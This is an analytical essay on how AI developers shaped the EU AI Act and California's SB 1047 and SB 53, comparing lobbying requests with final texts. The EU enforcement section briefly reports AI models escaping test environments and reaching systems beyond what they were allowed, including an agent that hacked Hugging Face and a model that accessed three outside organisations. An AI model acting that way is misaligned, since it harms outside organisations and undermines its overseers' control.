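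The Commission at first refused a delay, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed one in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The law firm Slaughter and May attributed the delay to intense lobbying by businesses and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. Verdict reported that President Trump had threatened tariffs over European digital rules that he thought discriminated against American companies.

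The amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

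Frontier developers gained much less than the companies that sell or use high-risk systems. The amendments did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. Mistral's founders wanted a delay, and they got one for other companies' products but not for their own models. Frontier developers still benefit indirectly, because many of their customers build high-risk systems and will have more time to comply.

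### Which developers moved the text

Mistral has the best claim to have changed the Act, and the change was towards lighter regulation. Soon after it began lobbying, three governments adopted a position close to its own, defended that position by pointing to companies like Mistral, and obtained concessions in the final talks. The French and German governments also wanted national AI champions for their own reasons, so Mistral may have given them an argument for their position more than a reason to adopt it.

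OpenAI had lobbied in the same direction a year earlier. It got more of its specific requests than Mistral did, but its own contribution is hard to isolate because Microsoft and Google also lobbied. Parliament would probably have created a separate category for foundation models even without OpenAI's seven-page document, because the success of ChatGPT had made the old categories look inadequate.

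There is little sign that any developer made the Act stricter. Anthropic has a modest claim to have influenced the code. Its safety framework was one of the first, and the code makes such a document compulsory for signatories whose models have systemic risk. But OpenAI and Google had also written frameworks by the time drafting began, and 16 companies had promised in Seoul to write them. Anthropic helped to invent a practice that regulators later adopted, which is different from persuading them to regulate. The legal duty behind the code came from the Act, which lawmakers had settled before work on the code started.

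### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission can use these powers before any harm occurs, and it also has a form of blocking power. On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

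The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores such requests eventually faces a fine.

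The AI Office's first hard cases came from a series of accidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

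Companies that signed the code have not always reported incidents as required. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Commission admitted that OpenAI, which had signed the code, did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these accidents. It regulates products on the market and exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers think this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over the escaped models. The Commission maintains that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. If these lawyers are right, Europe's strongest powers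 have the least force during internal testing, when these accidents happened.

Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

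By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the legal powers existed, but told Soares that the AI Office needed more money, expertise and political backing to use them.

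## California's SB 1047: amended, then vetoed

By February 2024, Congress had done nothing about the licences Altman wanted. That month Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophes and let California sue them if they did not. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Before it passed, Anthropic asked for more than a dozen specific changes in a letter that is now public, so its requests are unusually easy to compare with the text that followed.

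### What the bill required before August

SB 1047 would have applied to a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that training the most advanced models of the day took about a tenth as many operations, so the bill, like Altman's licences, would have applied to future products. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

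Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, equally destructive crimes by a model acting on its own, or other harms of comparable severity. Before release, the developer had to assess the model for these dangers and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 it would need a certificate from an outside auditor.

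The committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime. The developer judged its own model and did not need the state's permission to release it, although the auditor's certificate came fairly close to being such permission. But the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. The fine could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. The state could seek these fines even if the model had harmed nobody, and this power became the main subject of Anthropic's letter.

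A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Cloud companies and developers would both have to publish uniform prices. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who told the attorney general about violations.

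The committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do. The law firm Orrick (2024) called them "substantial compliance obligations". Both descriptions are reasonable, because under SB 1047 a company might have had to defend its previously voluntary framework in court.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it but had little success at first. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

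### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the bill's last stop before the full Assembly. Anthropic did not support the bill as written, but it agreed that AI companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that the law should require every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to write and publish a safety protocol.

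Anthropic mainly objected to letting the state decide in advance what a good protocol contains, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own framework was less than a year old, and its leaders had spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Officials who had never built such a model could easily choose the wrong standard, and companies would then put their effort into meeting it. Anthropic granted that enforcement before any harm occurred might make sense in a more mature industry.

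Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Each company would decide what to put in its protocol. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. This was a considerable concession, because Anthropic might one day be liable itself. The letter gives the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, who has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

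Deterrence works badly, however, on companies that do not believe in the danger. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion in damages (both numbers are invented). A developer that thinks the precaution removes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe expects to save $100 million and takes it, while one that thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent expects to save only $10 million and does not. Anthropic saw this freedom as an advantage because it would make the bill appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could skip precautions "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A law that lets sceptics skip expensive safeguards also does little to relieve the competitive pressure on careful companies.

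In Anthropic's defence, its proposal went beyond liability. The state could still act before any harm if a company had no safety protocol or ignored or lied about the one it had, or if it created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The worry about bad standards was also fair in 2024, when the industry had only a few safety frameworks and little experience using them.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them.

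### Sixteen requests

On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3, with amendments from Wiener. Calvin summarised the amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August, and the California Legislature then passed it as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

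| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Limited developers' main fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, but allowed court orders against other violations too | Partly adopted |
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker "reasonable care", but still listed what a protocol must contain | Partly adopted |
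| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Did so | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its duties to the existing Government Operations Agency and kept a supervisory board | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped it | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them | Refused |
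| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Also protected those who report any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept them in, but let them use the developer's own reporting process | Partly adopted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing | Required details of specific tests before release instead of before training, but still enough for outsiders to repeat them | Partly adopted |
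| Make sure that outsiders can test a model before the developer has finished its own assessment | Allowed "reasonable evaluation" before the assessment | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and the term "perjury" | Removed them | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and drop the catch-all category | Did neither | Refused |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the new agency | Required publication, but also yearly statements to the attorney general | Partly adopted |
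| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Set the threshold at $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not mention secure storage | Partly adopted |
| Give developers 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

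A company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties when its spending reaches the fine-tuning threshold. For an original model that cost $100 million, the threshold is $10 million under both Anthropic's formula and the final bill. For one that cost $1 billion, it is $100 million under Anthropic's formula but still $10 million under the bill.

Anthropic later described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The legislature fully adopted four of Anthropic's sixteen requests, partly adopted eight and refused four. Counting each partial adoption as half gives a total of eight, which matches Anthropic's description. The exact match is partly luck, since someone else might divide the requests differently or count the fine-tuning threshold as a full success.

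The requests also differ in importance. The deadline for reporting an incident matters much less than whether the state can fine a company before a catastrophe. The legislature limited fines even more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the final bill, the attorney general could have sought large fines for these violations only if they also caused harm or an imminent risk. Otherwise the state would mostly have had to ask a court to order the company to comply.

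Such orders were one of Anthropic's remaining worries, because the attorney general could seek them before any harm occurred and for a breach of any part of the bill. The amendments may have widened this power. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version allowed orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat, a limit that the final text does not contain. Calvin pointed out that under existing California law, courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

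The audit requirement became stricter in some ways and weaker in others. The June version required developers to get a certificate from an auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final bill required yearly audits from 2026, under binding state rules, but the auditor only had to write a report, so a developer could release a model without the auditor's approval.

"Halfway" therefore fairly describes how much of Anthropic's list the legislature accepted, but it slightly understates what the company gained. Anthropic's most important request was to end fines for inadequate precautions that had not yet endangered anyone, and the legislature granted it. Most of the requests it refused outright concerned secondary matters. But the legislature did not adopt the pure deterrence model, because it kept the audits, the court orders and the list of what a protocol must contain.

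Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, called the amendments "more about optics than substance". In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he said they appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. But the change to the fines was substantial. His complaint about who benefited is fairer, though the fine-tuning threshold did protect people who adapt open models on small budgets.

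### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments. They came 23 days after its letter, and Wiener said they took its concerns into account. Some also match specific points in the letter, such as the $10 million figure for fine-tuning and the rule that courts should consider the quality of a company's protocol.

But other organisations also asked for several of the changes, some of them before Anthropic did. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, objected to the new agency, the penalty of perjury and the deletion of models. In June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, the Assembly committee recorded that Wiener had committed to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions. Calvin attributes the end of uniform pricing to feedback from startups and larger companies. Wiener would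 probably have softened the bill that summer even without Anthropic, though perhaps not in the same way.

Anthropic could offer Wiener conditional support. He had little reason to make concessions to the Chamber of Commerce, which would probably have opposed the bill anyway. A frontier developer that said it could accept the bill would have been much more useful to him, because it would have weakened the claim that the industry could not comply.

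### A cautious letter to the governor

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding, "However, we are not certain of this." Amodei, who signed the letter, said companies like Anthropic could probably comply with the bill, and that serious misuse of AI could be as little as one to three years away. He thought the bill's main benefit was requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, since some companies still had none and nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs.

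In the letter, Anthropic also listed what it still disliked, including the court orders, the state's power over auditors, the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline. It said these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers carefully. It blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had "underrated" the side effects of burdensome rules until very late.

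In the letter, Anthropic gave the bill more support than it had promised in July, when it committed to supporting the bill only if it got every change. But it never asked Newsom to sign, and he could find reasons in the letter either to approve the bill or to veto it.

The letter also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once companies knew more about what worked. In June 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule, Amodei called for mandatory testing. This makes it harder to dismiss the 2024 argument as a pretext for avoiding strict rules indefinitely.

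### The opposition

No other major frontier developer took a similar position. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI among the companies that resisted the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models for reasons of national security and American competitiveness. This was partly consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency, although the licences he wanted then would have been stricter than SB 1047. Congress was not close to passing any rules, so opposing the California bill in practice meant having no binding rule for the time being.

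Google also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, especially on open-source models. Meta had more reason to worry than its rivals, because anybody can modify a model once its weights are public, and the bill made the original developer partly responsible for modified versions. The August amendments helped somewhat by making clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and that it had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But McKinley had already called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta declined to discuss the amendments.

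Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. They included Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who represent parts of Silicon Valley. They sent the letter on the day the committee approved the amendments, so they had little chance to reconsider in light of the changes.

The bill also had prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was itself building frontier models.

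The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill was weaker than the version the Senate had passed in May, but eight more senators voted against it. The amendments may still have won over some doubters.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the number needed to override a veto, and California's legislators had not overridden one since 1979.

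In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that a large model would have to meet strict standards even for "the most basic functions", while the bill did not account for whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

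Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who said the state had no role in the national security risks of AI, and he thought a "California-only approach" might be justified if Congress did nothing. In taking these positions, he fairly directly rejected OpenAI's main argument.

Newsom's stated objections do not explain the veto very convincingly. If small models can also be dangerous, that is more a reason to add them to the bill, or to pass another one, than to leave large models unregulated. European lawmakers had already found that rules based on use work poorly for models that can do almost anything. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law that also singles out large developers.

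Anthropic's amendments dealt with different problems from the ones Newsom raised in his veto message. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, a smaller bureaucracy and more freedom for companies to design their own protocols. In the message, Newsom objected to the bill's threshold and its lack of attention to how models are used. Anthropic's version had the same threshold and also ignored use, so both objections would have applied even if the legislature had adopted all sixteen of its requests. Newsom may also have had unstated reasons. He begins the message by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Most of the best-known ones did not want the bill.

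### Amodei's explanation

In December 2026 Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X, replying to a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a full translation, *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

Amodei wrote that he and his colleagues soon concluded that a veto of SB 1047 was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that Anthropic did not yet count as large. They also concluded that all the large companies detested the bill, far more than they disliked legislation in general. He was fairly sure the original version never had a chance of becoming law, so he looked for a compromise.

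Amodei says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read it repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, and studied how regulation had worked in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs and discussed them with Wiener's team. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal language, and Amodei wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the other companies decided even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic believed further concessions would make the bill not worth supporting. After the August letter, which he describes as cautious support, he called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

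If this is accurate, Anthropic did much more for the bill than the public record shows. The matches between the letter and the amendments are also harder to interpret, because Amodei had discussed possible designs with Wiener's team before Anthropic sent the letter. Some of the letter's requests may have been changes Wiener was already willing to make.

The account is limited as evidence because Amodei wrote it more than two years later to defend his company, and only the people involved can confirm the private conversations. But the parts that anyone can check are consistent with the record. Anthropic proposed a detailed compromise, did not join the other companies in opposing the resulting bill, and wrote to the governor.

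Amodei's claim that a large company has to be at least neutral for a bill to pass is harder to test. The veto is consistent with it but has many other possible explanations, including that the governor simply disliked the bill. Amodei says that SB 53 became law after its author made compromises to bring one large company besides Anthropic to neutrality. That is a second case in favour, but it also rests on his account. Musk's support for SB 1047 is a possible counterexample, depending on whether xAI counted as large in 2024. The EU passed the AI Act despite heavy lobbying by large developers, though they won concessions. The claim is more plausible for California, where the governor alone can veto a bill that both chambers have passed.

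### Did Anthropic weaken a bill that failed anyway?

Some AI safety advocates criticised Anthropic's role at the time and still do. They argue that it used its reputation for caution to obtain a weaker bill, which was vetoed anyway. Wiener gave up fines for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and received a hesitant letter from Anthropic in return. The concessions could also be hard to reverse, because opponents of the next bill can treat them as the starting point.

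Amodei replies that these critics misunderstood the politics. If the original bill had no chance, Anthropic did not deprive California of a stronger law, and a compromise was the only way to get any law. He also argues that advocates demanded too strong a bill and made the debate on social media too partisan, and so unintentionally helped create the coalition against regulation that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. He adds that Anthropic also faced pressure from the other side, including threats from an investor who wanted it to oppose the bill completely.

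Amodei is probably right that the original bill would have failed. Newsom vetoed a version with weaker enforcement and no new division, and it is hard to see why he would have signed a stricter one. This is the best defence of Anthropic's strategy. But by Amodei's own reasoning, Anthropic was too small for its support to save the bill, so the strategy could succeed only by winning over a large company or the governor, and it won over neither.

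The charge that advocates created the opposition is weaker. The Chamber of Commerce was already fighting the bill in April, and the large companies had their own reasons to dislike liability and fines. A fierce campaign may have hardened their position, but Amodei's only evidence for this is his own impression.

The critics have a better case about what came afterwards. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic had argued in its July letter that companies should publish their protocols and that the state should let them decide the contents. However, it had also wanted companies held liable for catastrophes, and in August it warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security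 practices" and face little more than public disapproval.

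## California's SB 53: a disclosure law

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. It is a transparency law, so large developers decide how strict their safety frameworks are. Anthropic had warned Newsom in August 2024 that such laws were weak, but a year later it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

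### From the veto to a new bill

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, was published in June 2025. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", without arguing for any particular bill. The report argues that developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and check those disclosures using outside evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers. It cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it.

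SB 53 was already in the legislature by then, but as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, in amendments he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous vote is therefore not evidence that senators, or the companies lobbying them, accepted those duties.

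A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter by adding yearly outside audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The audits would start in 2030, so that enough auditors would exist by then. To spare startups, the committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

### What the law requires

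The final law places some duties on every frontier developer, which it defines as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | Every frontier developer | Developers above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
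| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state confidential summaries of the risks, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The same |
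| Whistleblowers | Do not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

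The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. It sets no standard for any of them. A company can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This allows changes like the ones Anthropic made to its framework in 2026.

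The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. This lets the state act before any harm occurs, but it cannot punish a company for making weak commitments. The maximum fine is also less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

The San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an accident that harms 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. This is somewhat misleading, because the fine punishes a failure to disclose or to follow the framework, and victims could still sue for the harm itself. The size of the fine matters more for deterrence. A company that would save $5 million by skipping a test it had promised to run could pay the maximum fine for one violation and still save money, so any further deterrence would have to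 come from publicity.

### What was cut, and who asked for it

When the bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September, the committee's staff listed more than a dozen ways in which it had become narrower since July "to address opposition concerns". These were the most important:

| The bill before the cuts | The final law | Who is known to have wanted the change |
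|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Unknown |
| Applied above $100 million in revenue | Full duties above $500 million; basic duties below | Unknown; trade groups opposed any revenue threshold |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Unknown; trade groups still called $1 million excessive for paperwork errors |
| Protected contractors who blew the whistle | Protects only employees responsible for safety risks | AI companies wanted fewer protected people, according to a sponsor |
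| Attorney general could update which developers the law covered | A state department advises the legislature | Unknown |
| Developers had to report any theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Unknown |
| Developers had to publish risk assessments of models used internally | Confidential summaries to the state | Unknown; trade groups wanted more protection for sensitive information |

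The new revenue threshold only partly cut back the bill. In July the committee had exempted developers below $100 million from the disclosure duties, but the final law requires at least a basic report from every frontier developer.

The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested each amendment, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The newspaper then requested the legislature's records. It received letters that companies and advocacy groups had sent to committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff, which the Senate Rules Committee may legally withhold (San Francisco Public Press).

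Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had also talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, and Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". In late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's industry opponents. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

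The governor's office is probably the most important name on this list. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener had more reason to satisfy him than to win a few extra votes. Companies could therefore influence the bill through Newsom without persuading Wiener. How much of this happened is unknown.

The evidence of company influence is strongest for the cuts to whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets or causing bad publicity. He did not name the companies, and he thought their concern deserved to be taken seriously. The working group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties, but the cuts removed protection from people such as outside testers and auditors, who are often contractors.

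SB 53 does protect some employees who warn of a danger before harm occurs, contrary to another conclusion by the San Francisco Public Press. According to the committee's analysis, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. But an employee in a safety role who warns of a smaller danger gets no protection from SB 53 unless the company has broken the law's disclosure rules.

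### The other companies and the trade groups

OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a news report from September 2025, it argued against "duplication and inconsistencies" between rules. It wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or international frameworks, which could have included the EU's code of practice. The final law contains a narrower version of this idea. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict, but the law has no such provision for international ones. OpenAI may have influenced this clause, but other companies that operate in many places would want it too.

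Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation, a fairly clear sign that it opposes state AI laws. At the September hearing, Assembly member Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position on the bill, and he answered that he couldn't speak for them.

The AI companies' trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They thanked Wiener for the changes so far, but wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations before being fined. They also wanted the bill to state clearly that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They objected to the whistleblower rules, arguing that California law already protected people who report illegal or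 unsafe practices.

The trade groups mainly argued that the law should focus on the risk of a model, not the size of its developer. They cited the expert working group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially dangerous models. But extending the full duties to small companies would have increased the burden on startups, which opponents of SB 1047 had said they wanted to protect. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million moved the bill further from what the trade groups said they wanted, so they probably did not ask for that change, at least not in public.

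The trade associations spoke for Google and the other companies that stayed silent, so the companies' silence is weaker evidence that they accepted the bill than it seems. Their silence still helped Wiener more than their open objections had in 2024.

### An endorsement after the last amendment

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the legislature amended the bill for the last time. The public endorsement came too late to change the text, so it could only help the bill pass and persuade Newsom to sign it.

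The endorsement probably made little difference in the legislature. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, 18 more votes than it needed, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September by 29 to 8. The endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom, because he could point to a leading California company that wanted the law. But his administration had already helped negotiate the amendments, so he would have been unlikely to reject the bill anyway. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer before the bill passed that he thought Newsom was about 75 per cent likely to sign it (*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*).

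Anthropic could still have influenced the bill earlier. It had given Wiener technical assistance and employed a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates. The company could have privately promised its support before the text was final, which would have given Wiener a reason to listen.

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) argued that SB 53 would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Without the law, it wrote, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic also said that the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did. If so, SB 53 required little new from Anthropic but made it harder for Anthropic and its rivals to abandon those practices.

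Anthropic also named three weaknesses. It said that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The last two changes would have partly reversed recent amendments, which had simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not asked for those amendments. Its endorsement did not mention the lost audits, the smaller fines or the exclusion of contractors, but that does not show that it wanted those changes.

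### Requests from 2024 that came back

SB 53 includes several changes that Anthropic had requested in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 and that the legislature had refused or only partly adopted.

| Anthropic's request in 2024 | SB 53 | In the bill by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | 15 days, except for imminent danger | 8 July 2025 |
| No catch-all category of catastrophic harm | Lists specific kinds of harm only | 8 July 2025 |
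| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Lists topics but sets no standards | 8 July 2025 |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Leaves them out | 5 September 2025 |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | Excludes all lawful activity of the federal government | 5 September 2025 |

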